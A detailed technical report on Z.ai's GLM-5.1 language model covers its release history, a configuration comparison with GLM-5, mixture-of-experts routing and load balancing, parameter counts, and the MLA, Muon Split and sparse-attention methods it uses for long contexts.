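# GLM-5.1: its architecture, the claim that it was trained on Huawei Ascend chips, and its MIT license

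## What is GLM-5.1, and how does it differ from GLM-5?

GLM-5.1 is a large language model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 7 April 2026. Z.ai built it mainly for software engineering. Given a task such as fixing a bug or building an application, the model writes code, runs it, checks the result and tries again, for hours if necessary. Anyone may download it under the MIT license. It has the same architecture as GLM-5, which came out eight weeks earlier, but different weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

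### The company

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai in 2019, China Daily (2026) reported, and Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds have backed it. The company was formerly called Zhipu AI, a name that the press still often uses and that appears in the copyright line of GLM-5.1's license. Its legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology.

Z.ai's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, making the company the first developer of large language models to go public. It was worth HK$57.5 billion (US$7.4 billion) at the end of that day, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. The listing raised about HK$4.35 billion, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised the company. In July a further share sale, on which Linklaters also advised, raised HK$31.41 billion, about seven times as much.

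### Tokens, layers and the stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GLM-5.1 has a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens. It computes the probability of each token coming next, given the text so far. It then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process, thousands of times for a long answer.

Each token enters GLM-5.1 as a list of 6,144 numbers, which 78 layers revise one after another. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, so that the use of a variable on line 900 of a program can depend on its definition on line 12. The second part works on each token's list separately. In all but the first three layers, the second part is a mixture of experts. It has 256 small networks, of which each token uses only eight, and one more network that every token uses. The model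 can take into account about 200,000 tokens at once, a limit called its context window.

Most of this work is multiplication by stored numbers called parameters, or weights, which determine what the model does. GLM-5.1 has about 754 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion of them to process each token. Z.ai distributes the parameters as 282 files of roughly 5.4 gigabytes each. At two bytes per parameter, they total about 1.5 terabytes.

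In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Mid-training continues this process on longer documents and more code. For GLM-5, the two stages together used 28.5 trillion tokens, according to the GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026), the model's technical report from the company and Tsinghua University. These stages produce a base model, which continues text well but does not follow instructions reliably.

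Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the model to imitate worked examples. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Inference means running the finished model. The parameters no longer change, and the process takes far less computation than training. Once the parameters are saved as files, any hardware with enough memory and suitable software can run the model, so a demonstration of GLM-5.1 running on a given chip is not evidence that it was trained on that chip.

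### From GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.4

GLM-5.1 belongs to a series that Z.ai has renewed every two months or so.

| Model | Release | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 28 July 2025 | 355 billion parameters, 32 billion active per token |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 744 billion parameters, 40 billion active; a cheaper form of attention |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | The network of GLM-5 with new weights |
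| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Context window of 1 million tokens; modified attention |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | The base model of GLM-5.2 with new post-training |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | New architecture; the model also reads images |

Between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, Z.ai released GLM-4.6 in September 2025 and GLM-4.7 in December. Sources differ by a few days on some of the dates. Z.ai's release notes, *New Released*, date GLM-5 to 12 February, but the company created a page for the model's weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, on 11 February. It created the GLM-5.1 page on 3 April, four days before the release. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service had GLM-5.2 from 13 June, and Z.ai released the weights to everyone on the 16th, according to Willison (2026), *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, but its release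 notes give the date as the 18th.

GLM-5.1 is three versions behind the newest model, GLM-5.4, which is available to subscribers. GLM-5.4 adds the ability to read images, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Its weights are not yet public. Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reported only that Z.ai plans to release them.

### One configuration, two sets of weights

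Z.ai publishes each model's weights with a configuration file, a short list of named settings. Software reads this file, builds a network to match it, and then loads the weights. Two models with the same settings have the same architecture, even if their weights differ.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows AI chips, compared the configuration files of GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 and found them identical except for one field, a software version number. Anyone can repeat the comparison. Hugging Face's *Add files using upload-large-folder tool*, the record of a copy of the GLM-5.1 release, includes one of the files, and a user's copy of GLM-5 on Hugging Face includes the other. A selection of the settings:

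| Setting | GLM-5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 78 | 78 |
| Numbers per token in each layer | 6,144 | 6,144 |
| Experts per mixture-of-experts layer | 256 | 256 |
| Experts chosen for each token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 64 | 64 |
| Earlier tokens that attention selects | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Longest context, in tokens | 202,752 | 202,752 |
| Vocabulary, in tokens | 154,880 | 154,880 |
| Version of the Transformers library | 5.0.2.dev0 | 5.4.0 |

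Transformers is a software library for loading and running models. The last row shows which version of it wrote the file, and this does not affect the network.

GLM-5.1 and GLM-5 are also the same size. SemiAnalysis gives 753,864,139,008 parameters for each set of weights, while Z.ai gives 744 billion for both models. The two figures describe the same network. The difference of about ten billion is roughly the size of one of its mixture-of-experts layers, and the weights include one layer beyond the 78, which drafts tokens ahead to speed up output. NVIDIA's *GLM-5*, a guide to converting and training the models with the chipmaker's software, treats that layer separately.

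NVIDIA, which had to make both models run in its tools, also describes GLM-5.1 as sharing GLM-5's architecture "with updated weights" in *GLM-5 / GLM-5.1 (MoE + DSA)*. According to NVIDIA's *GLM-5, GLM-5.1, and GLM-5.2*, the same conversion code handles both models because their parameter blocks have corresponding layouts. A later minor release, GLM-5.2, needed additional settings because Z.ai had changed how its layers select the earlier tokens they attend to.

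Anyone already running GLM-5 could move to GLM-5.1 by replacing the model files with new ones of the same size. But Z.ai raised its price per token by roughly 40 percent, according to *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The increase cannot come from a larger model, because GLM-5.1 has the same architecture as GLM-5 and needs the same amount of computation for each token.

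### What Z.ai has published about the new weights

The two models' identical configurations don't show how Z.ai produced the new weights, and Z.ai has published no technical report on GLM-5.1. The model card, the description that accompanies the weights, links to a blog post and to the technical report on GLM-5, and asks researchers who use either model to cite that report. Z.ai's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, does the same for the whole series. But the report dates from 17 February 2026, seven weeks before GLM-5.1 came out. It covers the network that the two models share and the training of GLM-5, not what Z.ai did afterwards to produce GLM-5.1.

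Z.ai wrote in its announcement, *GLM-5.1 Open Source*, that GLM-5 and earlier models made quick gains on a hard optimization problem and then kept trying familiar methods even after these stopped working. The company wanted GLM-5.1 to change its strategy when progress stalled and to remain useful in the eighth hour of a task. The release notes have one sentence on how it was trained, which lists supervised fine-tuning over multi-turn exchanges, reinforcement learning and "a process-quality evaluation framework". The last phrase suggests that Z.ai scored the steps of the work as well as the result, but the company does not explain it or give the data, the amount of training or the hardware.

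GLM-5.1's configuration file is public, and the GLM-5 report explains most of what is in it. DeepLearning.AI's article lists "specific architecture, training data and methods" as undisclosed, which is right about the data and methods but too strong about the architecture.

Z.ai almost certainly built GLM-5.1 on GLM-5's base model rather than training a new one, though neither the model card nor the announcement says so. The release notes mention only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are both part of post-training, and the eight weeks between the releases is little time to repeat a pre-training run of this size. In Z.ai's tests, the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose only from 86.0 to 86.2, while the programming scores rose by much more. This would be expected if the two models got their general knowledge from a common base and the new training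 focused on how the model carries out tasks. DeepLearning.AI likewise judged that GLM-5.1 "appears to follow" GLM-5 in its pre-training.

Still, this is an inference. When GLM-5.3 came out, Z.ai said, as quoted by SemiAnalysis, "It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 ..." The corresponding documents for GLM-5.1 contain no such statement, and extra mid-training on code, for example, would not show up in the configuration file.

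The rest of this report uses the name GLM-5.1 when describing the network's structure, which is documented in its own configuration file, and when citing anything that Z.ai or outside testers have published specifically about the newer weights. It otherwise uses GLM-5 when describing training data and methods, because Z.ai's technical report describes that model. Those descriptions apply to GLM-5.1 only to the extent that Z.ai reused the earlier work.

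Readers who have seen GLM-5.1 in the news will probably want to know how it is built, how a network of its size can run at a reasonable cost, which chips Z.ai trained it on, and what they may do with the weights. A widely repeated claim is that Z.ai trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the guide linked from the model card is for running the model on those chips, not for training it.

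## How can a model of 754 billion parameters use only 40 billion at a time?

Almost 98 percent of GLM-5.1's parameters belong to small networks called experts. Each mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has 257 experts, but a token passes through only nine of them, so the parameters of the other 248 are not used for that token. The next token may go through a different set of nine.

### One token in one layer

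A token reaches the second part of a layer as a list of 6,144 numbers, x. A small component called the router holds another list of the same length, rᵢ, for each of the 256 experts it can choose from. It multiplies x by rᵢ number by number and adds up the products. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

sᵢ = σ(x · rᵢ)

The sigmoid scores each expert independently. The main alternative, softmax, makes all the scores sum to 1, so raising one lowers the rest. Wang, Gao and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University found that the sigmoid gave better results (*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024). The GLM models use their routing method.

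The router next adds a small correction, bᵢ, to each score and picks the eight experts with the highest totals. The correction affects only this choice. To decide how much each chosen expert counts, the layer goes back to the original scores, divides each by the sum of the eight, and multiplies by 2.5:

gᵢ = 2.5 × sᵢ / (sum of the eight chosen scores)

Each chosen expert turns x into a new list of 6,144 numbers, Eᵢ(x). So does the shared expert, which every token uses and which, according to Oakland University's *Mixture of Experts (GLM-5)*, captures general knowledge. The layer computes a weighted sum,

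y = E_shared(x) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), over the eight chosen experts,

and adds y to the token's list, which moves on to the next layer. Because of the factor of 2.5, the eight weights sum to 2.5, while the shared expert has a weight of 1. Without the factor, all eight chosen experts together would count only as much as the shared one.

DeepSeek's V3 model uses nearly the same procedure, but its router first sorts the experts into groups and discards the low-scoring groups before picking individual experts, according to *DeepSeek MoE Routing Algorithm*. GLM-5.1's configuration sets the number of groups to one, so its router chooses from all 256 experts.

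### How training keeps the experts evenly busy

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. The other experts then get too little training to become useful, while the overused ones slow the computation, as *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains.

The standard remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce along with the prediction error. The penalty is calculated by multiplying each expert's share of tokens by its average score and adding up the products. The total is high when the same few experts lead on both measures. But the penalty also pulls the parameters away from values that would predict text better, so a stronger penalty spreads the load more evenly but makes the model worse.

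The corrections bᵢ, which all start at zero, avoid this trade-off. After each batch of training text, the training program counts the tokens that each expert received. It lowers the correction by a fixed step, such as 0.001, for every expert that received more than the average, and raises it by the same step for every expert that received less. Suppose expert A scores 0.60 for a token, expert B scores 0.59, and only one place is left. If A was overloaded and B underloaded in each of the first ten batches, their corrections are −0.01 and +0.01. Their totals are then 0.59 and 0.60, so the token goes to B. B's weight still depends on its original score of 0.59. This method adds nothing to the error that training tries to reduce.

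Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In the larger model, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 52 percent more than an even share of tokens with the auxiliary loss, and 4 percent more with the corrections. The corrections also lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.97 to 7.92. In the smaller model, they reduced the excess load from 72 percent to 4 percent and perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50. The corrections improved balance greatly but prediction by less than 1 percent, and both models were at least 250 times smaller than GLM-5.1.

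With a step of 0.0001, the load took a long time to even out, and with a step of 0.01, the corrections fluctuated late in training. Another approach lets each expert pick a fixed number of tokens, which balances the load perfectly. But later tokens can then influence which experts process earlier ones, which leaks information about the words the model is supposed to predict. The corrections depend only on previous batches, so they don't cause this problem.

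Z.ai adopted the method in GLM-4.5. The GLM-4.5 Team's technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), gives the step as 0.001 for the first 15 trillion tokens and zero after that, which froze the corrections. Z.ai also kept a very weak auxiliary loss, with a weight of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. The *GLM-5* report uses GLM-4.5's training settings wherever it does not list its own, so Z.ai probably trained GLM-5 in the same way. If so, the usual description of the method as free of auxiliary loss is not quite accurate for these models.

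### Where the 744 and 754 billion come from

The sizes in GLM-5.1's configuration file are enough to count its parameters. Each expert consists of three matrices, or grids of numbers. Two of them each turn the token's 6,144 numbers into 2,048. The expert combines the two results, and the third matrix turns the combined result back into 6,144 numbers. One expert has 3 × 6,144 × 2,048 = 37.7 million parameters. A layer's 257 experts have 9.7 billion in total, about as many as a small language model.

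The first three layers, called dense layers, have no router. Each has a single network that every token uses, with the same form as an expert but six times as wide. The remaining parts are attention, the routers, and two tables with a row for each of the 154,880 tokens in the vocabulary. The input table turns each token into its first list of 6,144 numbers, and the output table turns the final list into a score for every possible next token.

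| Part | Calculation | Parameters, in billions | Used for each token, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 257 × 37.7 million × 75 layers | 727.61 | 25.48 |
| Attention | 174.4 million × 78 layers | 13.60 | 13.60 |
| Networks in the dense layers | 3 × 6,144 × 12,288 × 3 layers | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Routers | 6,144 × 256 × 75 layers | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Input table | 154,880 × 6,144 | 0.95 | one row |
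| Output layer | 154,880 × 6,144 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Main network** | | **743.91** | **40.83** |
| Extra layer for multi-token prediction | | 9.95 | |
| **Everything in the files** | | **753.86** | |

The figure for attention includes 9.4 million parameters per layer for the indexer, the small network that selects which earlier tokens to attend to.

The main network has 743.9 billion parameters, which Z.ai rounds to 744 billion. The files also contain an extra layer for multi-token prediction (MTP), which drafts tokens ahead. This layer has its own 257 experts, router and attention, plus a 75-million-parameter matrix that merges its two inputs, for a total of 9.95 billion parameters. With it included, the count exactly matches SemiAnalysis's figure for the files. The layer accounts for the difference between sources that give 744 billion parameters and those that give 754 billion.

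A note in the *GLM-5* report describes a different counting method, which includes the MTP layer but excludes the input table and the output layer. That would give 752 billion parameters, not the 744 billion in the table below the note. The same method gives the correct total for GLM-4.5, 355 billion, and that model's report has a nearly identical note. Z.ai probably copied the note without checking it against the new total.

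### The active parameters

The last column of the table counts only the parameters that a single token uses. The token uses nine experts in each of 75 layers, or 25.5 billion parameters, and all of the attention parameters. Attention accounts for less than 2 percent of the main network's parameters but a third of those a token uses. The total is 39.9 billion without the output layer and 40.8 billion with it, which agrees with Z.ai's figure of 40 billion.

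Some early web pages give 44 billion instead. BestHub's *Inside GLM-5* attributes the number to an analysis of code, and Sebastian Crossa's launch article for LLM Stats also uses it. The configuration does not support this figure, because the count reaches only 42.4 billion even with the whole input table and the active part of the MTP layer included.

### What sparsity saves and what it costs

Each active parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. GLM-5.1 therefore needs roughly 80 billion operations per token, while a dense network of the same size would need about 1.5 trillion. These estimates leave out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which depends on the length of the text. The saving applies to both training and inference.

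Using only 40 billion parameters per token reduces computation, but not the amount of memory needed. Any token may need any expert, so all 1.5 terabytes of weights have to be in memory. A server that answers many users at once processes their tokens together, and those tokens collectively use most of the experts. If experts were selected evenly and independently for each token, 32 tokens would use about 64 percent of a layer's experts, and 100 tokens would use about 96 percent. The chips on such a server therefore have to read nearly all the weights from memory at every step.

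No single chip has room for the whole model, so operators spread the experts over many chips, which is called expert parallelism. NVIDIA's example for fine-tuning GLM-5.1 uses 256 of its H100 chips and divides each layer's experts among 64 of them, four to a chip. In every MoE layer, the chip handling a token sends the token's list of numbers to the chips that hold its eight experts, then adds up the results they return. At two bytes per number, the list is 12 kilobytes. If all eight experts are on other chips, sending the lists out and the results back over 75 layers moves almost 15 megabytes for one token.

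Uneven loads make the waiting worse, because a layer can't finish until its busiest chip does. The corrections to the router's scores are fixed once training ends, so a server that receives mostly one kind of text may overload certain experts. *glm4 moe*, the code that the popular open-source program vLLM uses to run GLM-4.5, has settings for keeping extra copies of experts.

### Fewer and wider layers than GLM-4.5

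GLM-5 has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-4.5 but uses only a quarter more for each token. GLM-5.1 inherited these proportions, which are close to those of DeepSeek-V3:

| | GLM-4.5 | GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 355 billion | 744 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 40 billion | 37 billion |
| Share active | 9.0% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
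| Dense layers | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| MoE layers | 89 | 75 | 58 |
| Numbers per token in each layer | 5,120 | 6,144 | 7,168 |
| Experts to choose from in each MoE layer | 160 | 256 | 256 |
| Width of an expert | 1,536 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Experts chosen for each token | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The growth from GLM-4.5 came from the experts. Each layer has 1.6 times as many, and each expert has 1.6 times as many parameters. A token still uses only eight of them and the shared one, so the extra experts increase the total parameter count but not the work per token. Larger experts do add to that work, and Z.ai offset part of the increase by removing 14 layers.

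Removing layers reversed an earlier decision. Z.ai had given GLM-4.5 fewer experts and more layers than DeepSeek-V3 because, according to the *GLM-4.5* report, it found that deeper models reasoned better. According to the *GLM-5* report, Z.ai then removed layers to reduce communication, because fewer layers mean fewer exchanges between the chips that hold the experts. The number of exchanges per token fell from 89 to 75, but each exchange now carries lists that are 20 percent longer, so the amount of data per token is about the same. The change therefore reduces the number of waits but not the traffic, which would have risen by about a fifth if Z.ai had widened the layers and kept all 89. The *GLM-5* report's discussion of the model's size includes no test of whether the shallower network reasons less well.

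The same passage puts the number of layers at 80, but GLM-5.1's released configuration has 78. NVIDIA's *GLM-5 and GLM-5.1* also gives 78. The report's own appendix lists 3 dense layers, 75 MoE layers and 1 MTP layer, which makes 78, or 79 counting the MTP layer. The figure of 80 may be rounded. It can't describe the released files, because two more MoE layers would add almost 20 billion parameters.

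Z.ai's later models use a similar share of their parameters at a time. GLM-5.2 also has 744 billion parameters with 40 billion active, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion with 18 billion active, or 5.6 percent, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*.

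## How does it handle 200,000 tokens of context?

GLM-5.1's context window of 202,752 tokens holds roughly 150,000 English words. With ordinary attention, a text of that length would need about a terabyte of memory in addition to the model's weights. Two methods from DeepSeek reduce the memory and computation needed. Multi-head Latent Attention (MLA) stores each earlier token in compressed form. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) lets each token attend only to the 2,048 earlier tokens that a small scoring network, the indexer, ranks highest.

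### Why long texts are expensive

The attention part of each layer has 64 heads, which work in parallel. For every token, each head computes three lists of 256 numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process token t, the head multiplies t's query by the key of each token s up to that point, number by number, and adds up the products. It divides each sum by 16, the square root of 256. Softmax then turns the results into weights, which the head uses to average the values:

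aₜₛ = softmax over s of (qₜ · kₛ / 16)

oₜ = Σ aₜₛ vₛ

If the query for a variable on line 900 matches the key for its definition on line 12, the definition gets a large weight, and its value makes up most of the head's output. The layer combines the outputs of all 64 heads into one list of 6,144 numbers.

Since every token needs a comparison with every earlier one, a text of L tokens takes about L²/2 comparisons per head in each layer. A text 100 times as long therefore needs 10,000 times as many comparisons. The count is 2 million for 2,000 tokens and 20.6 billion for a full context window.

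A long context also takes a lot of memory. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the model writes, so the software keeps them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. Ordinary attention with GLM-5.1's heads would store 64 × (256 + 256) = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number and 78 layers, that is 5.1 megabytes per token. A full window would take up 1.04 terabytes, about two-thirds the size of the model's weights, and every user's text needs its own cache.

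### Storing 576 numbers instead of 32,768

A common remedy is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key and one value. With eight groups and 128 numbers in each key and value, the cache holds 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), grouped-query attention saves memory but performs worse than ordinary attention, while MLA saves more and performs better.

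MLA compresses the keys and values of all heads together. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the procedure, and GLM-5.1's configuration gives the sizes. A matrix reduces the token's 6,144 numbers, hₛ, to a list of 512, called the latent:

cₛ = W_down hₛ

Another matrix produces 64 numbers, rₛ, that carry the token's position. The cache holds only cₛ and rₛ, 576 numbers in all. From them, head i can rebuild its own key and value:

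kₛᵢ = [Wᵢᴷ cₛ ; rₛ]

vₛᵢ = Wᵢⱽ cₛ

Each head's key combines 192 numbers rebuilt from the latent with the 64 position numbers that all heads share. The value has 256 numbers, all rebuilt from the latent.

The software can avoid rebuilding the keys of 200,000 tokens for every new word, which would be slow. Multiplying a query by a rebuilt key gives the same result as transforming the query first and then multiplying it by the latent: q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c. Each head therefore transforms its query once and compares it directly with the stored latents. The model keeps position separate because this shortcut would otherwise fail. It encodes position by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle that grows with the token's place in the text, so if it rotated the rebuilt part of the key, the query would need a different transformation for every earlier token.

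| Form of attention | Numbers per token in each layer | Cache per token, 78 layers | Cache for 202,752 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 64 heads | 32,768 | 5.1 MB | 1,036 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 2,048 | 319 KB | 65 GB |
| MLA | 576 | 90 KB | 18 GB |

### Muon Split

In Z.ai's own tests, MLA at first did worse than grouped-query attention. The *GLM-5* report connects this to Muon, Z.ai's optimizer, which is the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training. The starting point is the gradient G, which shows how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter. For each matrix W, Muon keeps a fading sum M of recent gradients, orthogonalizes it, and subtracts the result:

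M ← μM + G

W ← W − η × orth(M)

Here μ sets how quickly old gradients fade and η sets the size of the step. Any matrix is a combination of independent directions, each with its own strength, and in M a few directions usually dominate. Orthogonalizing gives all of them a strength of 1, which is meant to help the network learn in the rare directions too, according to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025). An exact calculation would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a fixed number of rounds of matrix multiplication, typically five, according to *NorMuon* (2025). *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites earlier work showing that Muon is roughly twice as compute-efficient as AdamW, an older and widely used optimizer.

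MLA causes a problem for Muon because a single matrix holds the weights for all heads. In GLM-5.1, the matrix that rebuilds the keys has 12,288 rows (192 for each of the 64 heads) and 512 columns, so it has at most 512 independent directions. If Muon orthogonalizes the matrix as a whole, all the heads have to share those directions, and the update for one head depends on the gradients of the others. Z.ai's Muon Split divides the matrix into one block per head and orthogonalizes each block separately. It does the same with the matrices for queries and values.

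Z.ai compared the variants on four tests:

| Variant | RACE (reading) | BBH (reasoning) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 79.6 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 38.5 |
| MLA | 77.8 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 33.5 |
| MLA with Muon Split | 79.9 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 36.7 |
| MLA-256 with Muon Split | 79.6 | 51.3 | 47.5 | 36.6 |

Muon Split reduced MLA's average deficit against grouped-query attention from 3.2 points to 1.4 across the four tests, so the report slightly overstates the result when it concludes that the two are level. Z.ai accepted this small loss in exchange for a cache less than a third of the size. The report also credits Muon Split with keeping the raw attention scores stable throughout pre-training, so Z.ai did not have to cap them.

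Outside tests suggest that the benefit depends on the model. *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters and ordinary attention. Splitting by head reduced the error faster at first, but orthogonalizing whole matrices gave a slightly lower final error, 3.2780 against 3.2799. Orthogonalizing the query and key weights in random groups of six heads gave the lowest, 3.2722. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on a related optimizer, reports higher errors throughout training with the split. It leaves the split out but still predicts that it will work well in settings like GLM-5's. Neither test used MLA, so they don't contradict Z.ai's result, but they give no reason to expect the same gain elsewhere.

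### Fewer, wider heads

MLA saves memory but requires more arithmetic. When the model is generating text, each head multiplies 576 numbers to score one earlier token, compared with 128 in grouped-query attention. Z.ai's variant, MLA-256, uses a third fewer heads and widens each from 192 to 256 numbers. This keeps training computation about the same but cuts the arithmetic for scoring earlier tokens during generation by a third. The last two rows of the table show little difference in quality.

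The right number of heads depends on the chip. All heads use the same stored latent, so adding heads increases the number of calculations the chip performs on each byte it reads from memory. It performs about 120 operations per byte with 64 heads, and would perform about 180 with 96. A chip that calculates quickly relative to how fast it reads memory can handle more heads without slowing down. The *GLM-5* report says that DeepSeek chose the number of heads in V3 to suit Nvidia's H800, and calls that number "inappropriate for other hardware". The report doesn't name the other hardware, and the remark is about running a model, so it is weak evidence about which chips Z.ai used for training.

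### Selecting 2,048 tokens

MLA shrinks the cache, but each token still needs a comparison with every earlier one. DSA replaces most of this work with a cheaper search. In every layer, the indexer decides where the main attention applies. For each new token t, the layer takes four steps:

1. The indexer computes 32 short queries of 128 numbers each, and a weight for each query.
2. It compares the queries with a single 128-number key that it has stored for each earlier token s, and computes a score.
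3. It keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
4. The 64 main heads run MLA on those tokens only.

The paper that introduced the method in its current form, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), gives the score as

Iₜₛ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ × ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

where j runs over the indexer's queries and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A query that doesn't fit a token therefore adds nothing to its score.

In a full context window, the 2,048 tokens that DSA selects are 1 percent of the text. For the last token, dense attention to every earlier token would take about 14 billion multiplications in each layer. With DSA, the main heads need 0.14 billion and the indexer 0.83 billion, so the total falls by a factor of more than 14. The savings in practice are smaller. According to the *GLM-5* report, DSA reduces attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for long sequences and halves the cost of handling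 128,000 tokens. DSA saves nothing on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, because it selects every token.

The indexer still scores every earlier token, so its total work grows with the square of the text's length. It needs one-seventeenth as many multiplications per earlier token as the main heads, and it can use 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. But the main heads' work per token stops growing at 2,048 tokens while the indexer's keeps rising, so beyond about 35,000 tokens the indexer does more multiplications than the main heads. At the end of a full context window, the 78 indexers together need about 130 billion operations per token, compared with 80 billion for all of the model's active parameters.

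DSA doesn't reduce the memory for the cache either. All the latents have to stay available because any earlier token might be among the 2,048 that the next token attends to. The indexers' keys add 4 gigabytes to the 18 that the latents take up for a full window, if the keys use two bytes per number.

### Converting a finished model

Z.ai trained GLM-5 with dense attention through the end of mid-training, then converted it to DSA using DeepSeek's two-stage procedure. In the first stage, the warm-up, the main model keeps its dense attention and its parameters stay fixed. Training adjusts only the indexers, bringing their scores, after a softmax, close to the main model's attention weights, which are added across all heads and scaled to sum to 1. In the second stage, the selection of 2,048 tokens takes effect and training adjusts all the parameters. The main model learns to predict text from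 the selected tokens, while the indexer continues learning to match the main attention within the selection.

| | GLM-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Texts per step | 14 | 16 |
| Tokens per text | 202,752 | 128,000 |
| Warm-up tokens | 2.8 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Tokens in the second stage | 20 billion | 943.7 billion |

DeepSeek used 47 times as many tokens as Z.ai in the second stage. GLM-5's whole conversion used less than 0.1 percent as many tokens as its pre-training and mid-training, which totaled 28.5 trillion. Z.ai judged this enough because the converted model performed about as well as the dense one on long texts. Z.ai also fine-tuned both models on the same examples, and they tied in training error and benchmark results.

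### Is it lossless?

The *GLM-5* report calls DSA "lossless by construction", and adds that it works in every layer without lowering quality. The report's own comparison of the two base models, on texts of 128,000 tokens, shows a less even result:

| Test | Dense MLA | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Finding several hidden facts, one per question | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding several hidden values for one question | 95.5 | 97.0 |
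| SQuAD (answering from one passage) | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several passages) | 66.3 | 63.0 |

The 3.3-point loss on HotpotQA shows that DSA is not lossless. Its design allows for loss, because a token outside the top 2,048 contributes nothing to that layer's attention output. However, DSA doesn't discard the token permanently, since it can still select it when processing the next token or in the next layer.

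The gain on SQuAD is larger than the loss on HotpotQA, and leaving tokens out is unlikely to explain all of the gain. The extra 20 billion tokens of training may have helped, or scores on these tests may vary by several points between versions of a model. If they vary that much, the loss on HotpotQA could also be partly chance. Sparse selection could plausibly do worst on questions that combine scattered facts, but one test without a margin of error is not enough to establish this.

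DeepSeek's results are similar. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, its first model with DSA scored four points higher than its dense predecessor, according to the *DeepSeek-V3.2* paper. The experiments therefore suggest that DSA reduces performance little or not at all on most tasks, though its design doesn't guarantee this. During reinforcement learning, even small inconsistencies in which tokens DSA selects can destabilize training.

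### The alternatives Z.ai tested

Z.ai also tried other ways of making attention more efficient on GLM-9B, an older model with 40 layers and grouped-query attention. With sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a running summary of fixed size, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the context. Z.ai tested one such method, Gated DeltaNet, and its own simplification, SimpleGDN, which reuses the existing query, key and value weights and adds no parameters. In all these versions, half of the layers kept full attention.

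Using sliding-window attention in every other layer, without further training, cut the model's score at 128,000 tokens from 75.28 to 6.51 on RULER, a set of tests that includes finding and tracking information in long inputs. When Z.ai instead searched for the layers where replacing full attention did the least harm, the score was 53.95. It then trained each version on 190 billion tokens. DSA was tested separately on GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model that uses MLA.

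| Method | Model | RULER at 128,000 tokens, full attention | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window in every other layer | GLM-9B | 75.28 | 44.93 |
| Sliding window in selected layers | GLM-9B | 75.28 | 69.59 |
| Gated DeltaNet | GLM-9B | 75.28 | 64.00 |
| SimpleGDN | GLM-9B | 75.28 | 67.03 |
| DSA, warm-up only | GLM-4.7-Flash | 79.21 | 71.35 |
| DSA, both stages | GLM-4.7-Flash | 79.21 | 78.86 |

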